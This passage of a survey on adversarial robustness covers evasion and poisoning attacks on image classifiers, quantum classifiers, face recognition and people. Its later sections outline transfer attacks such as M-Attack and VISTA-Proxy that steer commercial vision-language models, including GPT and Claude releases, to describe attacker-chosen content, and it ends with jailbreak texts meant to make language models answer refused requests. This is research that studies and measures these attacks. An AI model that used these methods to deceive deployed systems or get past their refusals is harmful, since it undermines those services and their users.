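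Lin and colleagues computed attacks on a separate network that compresses and rebuilds photographs, with a budget of 0.6, or 30% of the pixel range from −1 to 1. The table gives the average squared error of the recalled photographs after projected gradient descent, for memories holding 100 photographs.

| Memory | How it learns | Recall error |
|---|---|---|
| **Modern Hopfield network** | gradient descent | 0.125 |
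| **Predictive coding network** | local prediction errors | 0.130 |
| **Convolutional restricted Hopfield network** | rotation of weights | 0.006 |

The predictive coding network did no better than the gradient-trained one, so a different learning method did not help by itself. The large improvement came when both the architecture and the training changed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

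Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the rotated weights. One step of recall multiplies the input by a projection matrix and then applies a function that never stretches distances. If $F$ is that step, then

$$\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x) \rVert \le \lVert \delta \rVert,$$

so recall never enlarges a perturbation $\delta$. But the proof covers only the memory. Before an image reaches it, an encoder compresses the image and rounds every number to +1 or −1. A tiny change to a number near zero can therefore become a jump of 2.

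They also never attacked the resistant memory directly, but used a surrogate because direct gradient attacks on recurrent memories are "less stable". A surrogate is a sensible way to give three different designs the same attacked images, but a model whose gradients are hard to use may still get some nearby inputs wrong. The task also has no labels, so a low recall error doesn't show that a classifier built this way would resist an attack on new photographs.

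### Quantum classifiers

A quantum classifier seems about as different from an ordinary neural network as a learner can be. In *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale*, West, Erfani and colleagues (2022) simulated such classifiers on ordinary computers. They encoded each image in the *amplitudes* of a quantum state, the numbers that determine the probabilities of its possible measurement results. Ten quantum bits have 1,024 amplitudes, enough for a 784-pixel image of a digit. They then applied 200 or 500 layers of adjustable operations to the state and measured it to get the label.

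The experiments used images of digits, clothing, ships and trucks, and faces with or without black hair. Adversarial images made against a small convolutional network also fooled a ResNet, but mostly failed against the 200-layer quantum classifier, even with perturbation budgets above 0.2 of the pixel range. Direct attacks on the quantum classifier quickly reduced its accuracy. The images from those attacks also fooled both ordinary networks and, to a lesser extent, the 500-layer quantum classifier.

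West and colleagues suggest that quantum classifiers learn features that ordinary networks can't easily detect. They point out that attacks on the quantum classifier changed images in ways that were meaningful to people. On pictures of clothing, for example, the attacks filled the gap between trouser legs or added sleeves to a T-shirt. Strong enough changes of this kind would alter the true label, which may be why the attacks also worked on ordinary networks.

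The mathematics gives a plainer account of the difference. The layers of the quantum circuit are linear and multiply together into a single matrix, however many there are. The score for label $k$ is therefore

$$s_k(x) = \frac{x^{\mathsf T} A_k\, x}{\lVert x \rVert^2},$$

where training determines the matrix $A_k$. This is a quadratic function of the image, and an ordinary computer can evaluate it for images of this size. The experiment compares convolutional networks with a constrained quadratic classifier. That attacks don't always transfer between such different functions is familiar from the constructed task with linear and quadratic models, and the quantum hardware isn't needed to explain it.

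The resistance also came with lower accuracy. West and colleagues proposed flagging an attack when a quantum and an ordinary classifier disagree. On pictures of clothing, the 500-layer quantum classifier and the small convolutional network disagreed on 736 of 1,000 attacked pictures, but also on 227 of 1,000 unaltered ones.

Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, tested whether the resistance holds for other quantum designs. They used simple 16-by-16 pictures of bars arranged in four shapes. One quantum model loaded the image into amplitudes, as West and colleagues had done. Another, a *re-upload* circuit, repeatedly fed in the pixel values as rotation angles. They compared both with a convolutional network and a *Fourier network*, an ordinary model that sums sine and cosine waves and is therefore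 mathematically similar to the re-upload circuit.

All four models were almost perfectly accurate on clean images but lost much of their accuracy under direct attack. At a budget of 0.1, attack images made with the Fourier network lowered the re-upload circuit's accuracy by 50 percentage points, so being quantum didn't protect it. The amplitude model resisted attacks made on the other models, but attacks made on it also failed against them, contrary to what West and colleagues had found. The changes these attacks made were scattered over the whole image and not meaningful, which fits their failure to transfer.

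*Quantum Transfer Learning with Adversarial Robustness for Classification of High-Resolution Image Datasets* (2024) reports that an earlier study also found that attacks made on ordinary classifiers transfer to quantum ones. The evidence therefore supports a claim about one way of loading images, not about quantum learning in general.

Wendlinger and colleagues also added a penalty on large input weights to the re-upload circuit's training, keeping its design and data fixed. The penalty limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. The *Lipschitz bound*, an upper limit on that rate, fell as follows.

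| Re-upload circuit | After 20 rounds of training | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | 73 | 106 |
| **Moderate penalty** | 18 | 20 |
| **Stronger penalty** | 14 | 12 |

The penalised circuits were better at resisting attacks crafted on the Fourier network, and attacks crafted on the circuits transferred to the Fourier network more often. Longer training without the penalty had the opposite effects. Whether an attack transfers between a quantum and an ordinary model can therefore depend on a training setting as much as on the kind of model. Adversarial training affects ordinary networks similarly, making them harder to attack and, at large budgets, better surrogates.

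### Do the same attacks work on people?

People learn from different data than machine-learning models do, and through different mechanisms. They usually still recognise an attacked photograph, but an attack can affect them without causing an error.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and others (2018) tested whether adversarial images affect people. They attacked an ensemble of ten image networks, with an added first stage that imitates how the eye blurs objects away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, four times the customary limit. People saw each picture for around 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns that cut short further visual processing, and then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

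In one condition, the picture belonged to one of the two classes and the attack pushed it towards the other. People made more errors on these pictures than on pictures to which the same perturbation had been added upside down. The flipped perturbation has the same size and contrast, so damage to the picture alone doesn't explain the extra errors. These were true misclassifications, but the people making them had barely seen the picture and sometimes mislabelled unaltered ones too.

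In another condition, the picture belonged to neither of the two classes people could choose from. They chose the attacker's label more often than the 50% expected by chance. The perturbation influenced their guesses, but it could not cause a misclassification, because both answers were wrong.

In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran and others (2023) showed people two altered copies of the same picture side by side, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. If the picture was of a vase, one copy might be altered to make networks answer "cat" and the other altered towards a different class. People picked the expected copy more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 out of 255.

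The experiment shows that people and networks share some sensitivity to the same faint patterns, which is a weaker finding than transfer. Suppose people pick the expected copy 55% of the time. That would happen if the perturbation settled one choice in ten and people guessed on the other nine. Everyone might still call the object a vase, not a cat, in both copies, and the attack's success rate would then be zero by any definition based on labels.

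Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested people on small perturbations made with ordinary networks and with adversarially trained ones. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks often changed the labels people gave, and could steer them towards a chosen category. Those from ordinary networks had almost no effect. An attack on people therefore needs a suitable surrogate network, and the ones that worked rely on larger and more meaningful parts of an object.

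These are the strongest known effects on people at budgets that researchers had assumed harmless. But if most people see a dog in the altered picture, it is hard to say that a network is wrong to answer "dog".

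## Attacks on the training data

An evasion attack targets a trained classifier, and two learning rules sometimes produce nearly the same classifier. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data before a classifier exists, and the damage depends on how the learning rule uses the altered data. Poisoning therefore tests the learning rule itself, since the same doctored photographs could ruin the classifier one rule produces and leave another rule's unharmed.

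### Two truths, one training set

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much poison any learner could withstand. Their learner draws examples of two classes. On each draw, the attacker gets to replace the example with probability $\beta$ and may substitute anything, including an example of the wrong class. The attacker knows the truth and the internal state of the learner, and has unlimited computing power. The learner has to reach an error rate below $\varepsilon$ on each class, with high probability, whatever the truth is and however common each kind of example is. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can do this if

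$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the threshold is $0.1/1.1$, or about 9.1%. A learner that must be more than 90% accurate on each class can therefore tolerate fewer than one corrupted example in eleven.

The proof uses the *method of induced distributions*, in which the attacker makes two different truths produce the same training data. Suppose a country has ordinary stop signs, ordinary speed limit signs and two rare designs, A and B. Either A is a stop sign and B is a speed limit sign, or the reverse. Either way, each rare design makes up 10% of its class. The attacker corrupts one example in eleven, each time replacing it with the rare design that belongs to the other class. The table shows what the learner receives, on average, in eleven examples labelled "stop sign".

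| | If A is the stop sign | If B is the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary stop signs** | 9 genuine | 9 genuine |
| **Design A** | 1 genuine | 1 planted |
| **Design B** | 1 planted | 1 genuine |

The numbers in the two columns are the same, and the words "genuine" and "planted" are not in the learner's data. The examples labelled "speed limit" match in the same way. In general, the genuine rare design appears with probability $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ and the planted one with probability $\beta$, and these probabilities are equal exactly at the threshold. An attacker who can corrupt more than that can get the same result by leaving some examples alone.

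The learner's classifier must give some answer for A and B. If it labels A "stop sign" and B "speed limit", it makes no errors under the first truth and misclassifies about 10% of each class under the other. If it labels both "stop sign", it misclassifies about 10% of the speed limit signs under either truth. So every learning rule fails under at least one of the two truths, though it may succeed under the other. Even if a rule chooses labels at random, its chances of success under the two truths add up to at most one, so every rule fails at least half the time under at least one of them.

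Knowing about the attack doesn't help the learner, nor does more data or computing time, because the attacker has made two possible training sets indistinguishable, much as an evasion attacker can make two classes indistinguishable. A rule that ignores its data and labels everything "stop sign" complicated the definition of a model-dependent attack, but here it fails whichever possibility is true, because the theorem requires accuracy on both classes.

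### What the threshold leaves open

The damage under the theorem is modest. If the two classes are equally common and the attacker corrupts 9.1% of the examples, a learner that gets all the ordinary signs right will misclassify 5% of signs, averaged over the two truths.

The attack also relies on the disputed cases being rare. If the rare design made up 30% of its class, the genuine examples would outnumber the planted ones by three to one, and a learner could go with the majority. Kearns and Li let the attacker have the worst possible mix of examples, so they don't show that 9.1% poison would have this effect on any particular collection of photographs.

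They also show that a learner can withstand a small amount of poison if it chooses from a finite class of classifiers that contains the truth. Suppose the target error rate is $\varepsilon$ and the attacker corrupts less than $\varepsilon/4$ of the examples. Any classifier in the class that agrees with at least a share $1-\varepsilon/2$ of a large enough sample will then very probably meet the target. A learner aiming for 90% accuracy can therefore withstand less than 2.5% poison, though finding such a classifier may take an impractical amount of time.

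Kearns and Li found attacks that beat a whole category of learning rules but fail against others. One such category is the rules that use only positive examples, those with the label "yes". Suppose such a rule is learning a *symmetric function*, whose label depends only on how many of the input's $n$ bits are 1. The learner has to decide which counts of ones get the label "yes". An attacker can choose a count whose true label is "no" and plant inputs with that count among the positive examples, about as often as each genuine count appears there. Without negative examples, the learner can't tell which count was planted.

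By this argument, no rule that uses only positive examples can tolerate a corruption rate of $\varepsilon/(n-1)$, which is 0.1% for 101 bits and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. But a simple counting rule that uses both positive and negative examples tolerates rates up to $\varepsilon/8$, or 1.25%. For each count, it predicts whichever label is more common among the examples. If the attacker corrupts 0.5% of the examples, the counting rule succeeds whatever the truth is, while every positive-only rule has some truth that it can't learn reliably. Both results are proved, so this attack is model-dependent in the strict sense.

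Malicious errors are harder to tolerate than random ones. Kearns and Li contrast their result with one by Angluin and Laird, who studied labels that flip at random. For some concept classes, efficient learners can tolerate any rate of random flips below one half. At those rates, design A still gets its correct label more often than not, so a learner can identify that label from enough examples.

### Poison fitted to a known learner

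Kearns and Li's attacker corrupts randomly selected examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares this with "nasty" noise, where the attacker also chooses which examples to corrupt. Mahloujifar and colleagues used concentration of measure, on which their evasion theorem also depends, to study an attacker who chooses which examples to replace but can only replace them with correctly labelled ones.

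They start with a deterministic learner that sometimes fails. Suppose that, on a random training set of $m$ examples, it has a chance $\delta$ of returning a classifier whose error exceeds some chosen limit. Then an attacker can cut its chance of success to $\gamma$ by replacing at most

$$\sqrt{m \ln\frac{1}{\delta\gamma}}$$

examples. With a million examples, a 1% failure rate and $\gamma = 0.01$, that is about 3,035 replacements, or 0.3% of the data. Even if only one training set in $10^{1000}$ were bad, about 48,000 replacements, or 4.8%, would be enough.

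The proof treats each possible training set as a point and each replacement as a step of length one. The training sets on which the learner fails have total probability $\delta$, and nearly every training set is within a small number of steps of one of them. The attacker looks at the actual training set, finds a nearby one on which the learner fails, and makes the replacements needed to reach it. A similar theorem lets the attacker choose one test input in advance, such as the stop sign at a particular junction. If the learner's classifier would have misclassified that input 1% of the time, the same 3,035 replacements raise the error rate on it to at least 99%.

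The attacker has to see the entire training set and know exactly which training sets are bad for this learner, which could take an impossible amount of computation. The attack in the theorem also produces a classifier no worse than the worst one the learner could have returned by bad luck.

More importantly for the question of learning rules, the attack need not work on a different learner. Suppose one rule fails when its training set happens to contain unusually many night-time photographs, and another fails when there are unusually few. The attacker must add night-time photographs to defeat the first rule and remove them to defeat the other, and no training set does both. If $F(a, c, L)$ means that learner $L$ fails when the truth is $c$ and the attacker uses $a$, the two theorems have these forms, leaving out their conditions:

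$$\text{Kearns and Li:}\quad \exists\, (a_1,c_1),(a_2,c_2)\;\; \forall L\;\; \bigl[F(a_1,c_1,L) \text{ or } F(a_2,c_2,L)\bigr]$$

$$\text{Mahloujifar and colleagues:}\quad \forall L\;\; \forall c\;\; \exists a\;\; F(a,c,L)$$

Kearns and Li choose the attacks before choosing the learning rule. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two designs is the stop sign, an attacker who always plants the other design in the training data defeats every learning rule at least half the time. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove the weaker claim that every learning rule has some attack that defeats it.

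An attacker who doesn't know which learner the target uses can build poison on a surrogate and hope that it transfers. This takes more work than evasion, because the attacker has to calculate how changing the poison would change the trained model. Demontis and colleagues found that the factors that affect how well evasion attacks transfer, such as the size of the target's gradients, also affect poison. They tested linear models, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks. They suggest that regularisation, which can shrink a model's gradients, may protect against both kinds of attack. A training setting can therefore affect how well poison transfers, even when the type of model stays the same.

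### Photographs that teach a network nothing

Some attackers poison their own data to keep a company from learning from it. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) altered photographs so that a network trained on them would fail on unaltered ones.

Their method runs projected gradient descent in reverse. An evasion attacker changes an image to *raise* the network's loss, while Huang and colleagues change it to *lower* the loss. They look for network weights $\theta$ and small changes $\delta$ that together solve

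$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

An attacker trains a network for a few steps, adjusts the changes to the images, and repeats until the network makes almost no errors on them. The changes then make the images so easy to classify that the network hardly needs to learn what a bird or a ship looks like. If every stop sign in the training photographs had a faint dotted pattern and every speed limit sign had faint stripes, a network could fit the photographs perfectly by telling dots from stripes. That would not help it recognize real signs, which have neither.

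They used one architecture, ResNet-18, to make the changes, then trained four architectures on the altered photographs. Each colour value could change by at most 8 out of 255. The table gives accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing would score 10%.

| Network | Trained on clean images | Trained on images with individual noise | Trained on images with one pattern per class |
|---|---|---|---|
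| **VGG-11** | 91.3% | 29.0% | 16.9% |
| **ResNet-18** | 94.8% | 19.9% | 16.4% |
| **ResNet-50** | 94.4% | 18.9% | 13.5% |
| **DenseNet-121** | 95.0% | 20.3% | 14.7% |

The noise transfers between architectures, but all four are convolutional networks, and Huang and colleagues trained them with the same gradient method and basic settings. The networks in the table therefore differ far more in architecture than in learning rule.

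*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) recounts one explanation for why the noise transfers, which is that even a linear classifier can separate the noise for different classes, giving networks an easy shortcut. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) fits this explanation, since it builds unlearnable data using only linear classifiers. Almost any network trained to predict labels would tend to learn a shortcut this simple, but a trainer can take steps to remove it.

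### Changing the training method

Huang and colleagues tried several such steps. Besides the usual random shifts, crops, flips and rotations, they tested four stronger ways of varying the images during training. All the results below are for ResNet-18.

| Change to training | Individual noise | One pattern per class |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 19.9% | 16.4% |
| **Blank out part of each image (Cutout)** | 19.3% | 14.6% |
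| **Paste in part of another image (CutMix)** | 22.4% | 16.2% |
| **Vary contrast, brightness, sharpness and angle (Fast AutoAugment)** | 42.7% | 22.9% |
| **Blend pairs of images and their labels (Mixup)** | 58.5% | 17.6% |

Blending images roughly tripled accuracy when each image had its own noise, but hardly helped when all the images in a class shared a pattern. Adversarial training worked much better, reaching about 85% accuracy. It trains the network on images altered by a simulated attacker, who can change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255, the same limit as for the protective noise. The attacker can cancel the noise, so the network can't rely on it and has to learn more robust features. Tripling the noise lowered accuracy only to 79%.

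This 85% is 10 points below the 95% that ordinary training reaches on clean images. The poison may account for only part of that gap, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data anyway.

Some protections fail against even smaller changes to training. Huang and colleagues found that random noise also protects images if every image in a class has the same pattern, but a trainer can get around it by stopping at about the fifteenth pass through the data, because the network learns some real features before it comes to depend on the noise. *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (2026) reports that random cropping easily weakens pixel-level protections on high-resolution photographs.

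A trainer can also start with a network that has already learned from other pictures. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of unlearnable data and proposes a method to address it. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) compares eight methods under several training arrangements. With all eight, networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached between 11.8% and 18.5% accuracy. Averaged over all the arrangements, which include pretrained networks, accuracy was 28.9% with the paper's own method and between 41% and 55% with four of its rivals. Ranking the methods by their results on networks trained from scratch therefore does little to show which will still protect data when the training method changes.

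Self-supervised learning, which trains on images without their labels, should be even harder to attack. Noise that works by predicting the label offers no shortcut to a learner that isn't trying to predict labels, although it could interfere in other ways. The face experiments by Huang and colleagues give some indirect evidence. They altered the photographs of 50 people in a collection of 10,575 people. A network trained on the collection recognised those 50 people in clean photographs only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But when they used the same network to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, it still did well on those 50 people, because it had learned how to compare faces from the other 10,525.

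*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reduced the 16% to 8% with perturbations that push a picture towards another class. This improves the result against a network that assigns names, but it doesn't stop anyone from using other people's photographs to learn how to compare faces.

### Altered data among clean data

Most unlearnable data also work only if the trainer has no other data. Huang and colleagues trained a network on a set in which 80% of the images had noise added, with one pattern per class, and the rest were clean. It reached 87.2% accuracy, slightly more than the 84.3% it reached when trained on the clean images alone. The altered images were nearly useless to the trainer, but they did no harm. That may be all a photographer wants, but it doesn't make the model fail. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports the same limit for six methods, with accuracy still between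 70% and 82% when 90% of the training images were altered.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) tries to overcome this limit by changing the images in a way that provably increases their *Bayes error*, the lowest error that any classifier could reach on them. The method aims to work even when only a small portion of the data is altered. If it succeeds, a trainer who can recognise the altered images could still discard them and learn from the clean ones.

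A guarantee of high Bayes error on the altered data limits every learning rule's accuracy on that data, but not necessarily on clean photographs, which are what the trainer cares about. If somebody flips 40% of the labels at random in a two-class problem, no classifier can predict the resulting labels with less than 40% error. A learner with enough examples may still recover the true rule, as Angluin and Laird's result shows for some classes of rules.

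Human learning also casts doubt on any claim that normal-looking photographs are unlearnable. Somebody who had never seen a stop sign could study the altered photographs and then recognise a real one, so the photographs still contain the information and at least one way of learning can extract it.

### Photographs that nobody can recall

In July 2020, researchers released Fawkes, a program that alters people's photographs before they post them, so that face recognition systems trained on the pictures will later fail to recognise the people in them. People had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021. A similar tool, LowKey, appeared in January 2021. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested both in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021).

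A typical system uses a *feature extractor*, a network that turns each face into a list of numbers. It names a new face by finding the stored photograph with the most similar numbers. Fawkes and LowKey compute small changes that fool known extractors, and rely on transfer to fool the rest. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used photographs of 530 celebrities and altered all the published pictures of 20 of them, one person at a time. The tools worked against one standard extractor, where the system failed to name the protected person in 55% to 77% of unaltered photographs, compared with 8% for people without protection.

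Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then changed the learner in two ways. A trainer who has access to the tool can run it on a public set of faces and teach the extractor to treat the altered and unaltered pictures of a person alike. This brought the error for protected people down to that of everyone else. It is much easier than adversarial training because the poison doesn't adapt to the model. A separate detector learned to spot altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall. They note that a tool with secret randomness for each user might resist this kind of training, but nobody had designed one.

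The other way requires no knowledge of the tool. The trainer keeps the old photographs and waits for a better extractor.

| Tool | Extractors it fooled | Extractors that resisted |
|---|---|---|
| **Fawkes, first version** | the one it was built on | all others tested |
| **Fawkes, April 2021 version** | the one it was built on and other standard ones | MagFace and an adapted CLIP |
| **LowKey** | all standard ones, including MagFace | an adapted CLIP |

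Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that this contest can't become an arms race. A user who learns of a better tool can alter new photos but not the ones a company has already copied. The company can apply each new learner to the old photos and ignore everything posted since. In one test, a user protected half of their photos with the first version of Fawkes and half with the newer version. The newer version alone caused a 100% error rate on the extractor it targeted, but the mixture caused only 6%. Leaking a single unaltered photo also greatly weakened the protection.

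The release dates make the experiments less decisive than the argument. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before the version of Fawkes that failed against it, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The first version of Fawkes also failed against older extractors. So the table mostly shows that these tools fail against learners, newer or older, that their designers didn't use to build them. The researchers also adapted CLIP themselves, and they accept that someone could design poison that fools the adapted version along with all the others.

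The argument doesn't need the dates, however. To protect a face for good, one fixed set of alterations must defeat every learner that anyone will ever apply to it, while the company needs only one learner that resists. That is the strongest of the claims about attacks and learners, and the tools have to meet it while leaving the person recognisable to friends. How soon a resistant learner will arrive is a matter of forecasting, but there is no proof that stands in its way. (Old evasion attacks face a similar test when researchers try them on newer models.)

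Kearns and Li's method suggests that permanent protection would require wrong labels on half the photographs. Suppose two strangers, Alice and Bea, agree that half of the pictures each posts under her own name will show the other. The training data would then look the same whichever face belonged to Alice, so no learner, present or future, could do better than guess between the two names. Neither could a person who had only those pictures. But pictures posted this way would make poor profile pictures, and a single correctly labelled photograph from an employer's website would undo the protection.

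## Old attacks tested on newer and deployed models

A photograph altered to protect a face has to defeat recognition systems built later. Researchers can test evasion attacks in a similar way by trying old inputs on newer models. By the patching argument, someone who knows an attack can always build a learner that resists it, but most designers of new models aren't trying to defeat any particular old attack. If an old attack stops working anyway, it depended on something about the earlier learners.

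### Photographs that fooled a ResNet-50

An attack can also use unaltered inputs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 ordinary photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassify, and named the set ImageNet-A.

Hendrycks and colleagues picked 200 ImageNet classes that nobody should confuse, and downloaded photographs of them from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph, and discarded the photograph if the networks classified any crop correctly or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they limited each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, to 15 photographs. They then chose clear pictures by eye. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the networks' test, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the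 selection by eye.

The table shows how other networks did. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, such networks usually score at least 90%, and random guessing would score 0.5%.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| **AlexNet** | 1.8% |
| **ResNet-50, newly trained** | 2.2% |
| **ResNet-152** | 6.1% |
| **Res2Net-152** | 22.4% |
| **DeiT-base, a transformer** | 28.2% |

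The ResNet-50 in the table was not one of the two used to filter the photographs, so the errors aren't specific to those two training runs. DeiT came out in 2020, after the photographs, and still got more than 70% of them wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% right, so the set doesn't fool every possible classifier. Many of the networks' mistakes seem to come from relying on backgrounds and textures, such as associating snow with shovels and bare wood with nails.

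Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to improve the ResNet-50 without changing its architecture. Adversarial training, which is meant to make a model resist small perturbations, lowered its accuracy to 1.7%. The best way of varying the training images raised it to 7.3%, and pretraining on about ten times as many labelled photographs raised it to 11.4%. They concluded that better architectures were more promising than more data.

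### What changed, and whether the models had seen the test

The largest improvement came soon afterwards from a different kind of training, in which Radford and others (2021) trained CLIP to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. CLIP scored 77% on ImageNet-A without training on ImageNet's labels, while a ResNet-101 with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored below 5%. CoCa, a larger model trained on both captions and labels (Yu and others, 2022), reached 90%, about the same as people.

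CLIP changed the data, the scale and the training objective together. Fang and others (2022) varied such factors separately and concluded that CLIP's robustness to unfamiliar kinds of photograph came mainly from its more varied training data, and that the captions and the objective contributed little. Training the ResNet-50 on ten times as many labelled photographs had helped only modestly, so variety may matter more than quantity.

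But the ImageNet-A photographs came from public websites, and a model trained on the web may have seen some of them, perhaps with the right name in the caption. It could then answer from memory. Seeing *other* photographs from the set is less of a concern, because when Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%.

A rough calculation suggests that memory can't explain most of CLIP's improvement. Suppose CLIP would have scored 28%, like DeiT-base, on photographs it had never seen. To reach 77% by memory alone, it would have to remember about two thirds of the photographs it would otherwise get wrong. Radford and others searched CLIP's training data for copies of test images from 35 collections and found a typical overlap of about 2%. CoCa's training data are private, so outsiders can't make the same check.

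The resistance therefore seems mostly real, and this fixed set of photographs is a model-dependent attack. But the procedure that produced it isn't tied to one model, because anyone can run it again with a newer network in place of the ResNet-50s. Even if that network misclassified only one clear dragonfly photograph in a thousand, a download of the original size would still yield about 80 misclassified photographs.

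### Services that attackers cannot inspect

A commercial service is a harder target than a downloaded network, because the attacker usually doesn't know its architecture, its training data or even its full list of labels. Liu and others (2016) built attacks on several ImageNet networks at once, and also sent altered images to Clarifai, a company that sells image labelling. More than half of the untargeted images got labels unrelated to the picture, but fewer than one in five of the targeted images got a label close to the attacker's choice. Amazon's digit classifier was a much easier target for Papernot and colleagues, partly because they had supplied its training data.

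Newer services use *vision-language models*, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. A 2023 attack on Google's Bard succeeded on 22% of images, and Bard rejected another 5%. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, March 2025) introduced M-Attack, which is much stronger.

To make a service describe a rusty pipe when shown a photograph of a bird, M-Attack alters the photograph until several versions of CLIP represent it with numbers similar to those for a picture of the pipe. At each step it compares only a random crop of the photograph with the picture of the pipe. Li and colleagues had noticed that failed attacks spread their changes almost evenly over the picture, and that about a fifth of the services' answers to such pictures were vague, using words like "blurry" or "abstract". The crops concentrate the changes into recognisable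 details. M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but far less often on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Attacks that don't aim for a chosen description need even less. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate and computed the attack over tilted copies of each photograph. When they asked GPT-4o whether the picture showed its true label, it wrongly answered "no" for 57 of 100 images. When they asked it to name the main object, they counted 75% of its answers as errors. The second figure is hard to interpret without the same count for unaltered photographs. ImageNet's labels include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a judge looking for "Norwich terrier" may reject "a dog".

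### The same attacks on later releases

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) re-ran M-Attack and a successor, FOA-Attack, on later models and compared both with its own attack, VISTA-Proxy. VISTA-Proxy covers parts of a photograph with grey squares, asks an open model, Qwen3-VL, to describe what remains, and concentrates its changes on the parts that alter the description most when covered. None of the three attacks queries the commercial models while making the images. The table shows success rates on 100 pairs of pictures, with a budget of 16/255.

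| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | VISTA-Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 96% | 92% | 93% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 81% | 84% | 81% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 9% | 20% | 64% |

The last column shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance to transferred images is mostly limited to those made the way M-Attack makes them. The M-Attack column alone suggests a broader resistance. The surrogates that supplied the gradients were public image encoders, which the attacker can use in either case.

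VISTA-Proxy makes its images without reference to the target, so the same 100 images can be sent to all three services. The attack then fails 7, 19 and 36 times, or 62 times in total, so at least 38 of the images fool all three services. At most 9 of M-Attack's images can fool all three, although its average success rate is 62%.

These rates depend heavily on the budget and on how closely the description must match the target picture. The next table gives results for VISTA-Victim, a stronger version that queries each target model 121 times per photograph to find its sensitive regions.

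| Budget and standard of success | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16/255, usual standard** | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| **16/255, much closer match** | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| **8/255, usual standard** | 82% | 46% | at most 5% |
| **4/255, usual standard** | 26% | 11% | 1% |

The usual standard is fairly reasonable. Three people judged 300 of VISTA-Proxy's results without knowing the automatic score, and their majority verdict agreed with the score 94% of the time. But a description can match the target picture broadly and still miss its details. When pixel changes are limited to 8/255, half the usual limit for these attacks, even an attack that queries the target model almost always fails on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

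Newer models are not always harder to fool. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that M-Attack succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 85% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Compared with the rates that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured on earlier releases, success fell by more than half for OpenAI's models and rose about ninefold for Anthropic's. The two teams may have used different surrogates and judges, so the exact changes mean little, but differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of judge alone.

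Zhao and colleagues also found that two overlapping crops of the same picture often gave almost perpendicular gradients, so successive steps of M-Attack moved in unrelated directions. They averaged over many crops at each step and made other changes, which raised the attack's success rate to 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Tests like these repeat a procedure and may produce new images each time. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) comes closer to testing a fixed attack, because it used the same 1,000 altered pairs of pictures and captions on two generations of small OpenAI models. The models had to judge whether each picture matched its caption. The results for SGA, an attack built on an open model, were as follows.

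| Size | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nano** | 69% | 33% |
| **Mini** | 69% | 47% |

The newer models resisted many of the pairs that had fooled the older ones, though far from all of them.

### Text attacks and mixed attacks

Some published attacks on language models are called "universal". These attacks are texts meant to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and "universal" usually means that one text works for many requests, not that it works on every model. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) reports that one family of these attacks succeeded on almost every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on only 6% of requests to GPT-4 and about 15% to GPT-4o, even with 200 attempts per request.

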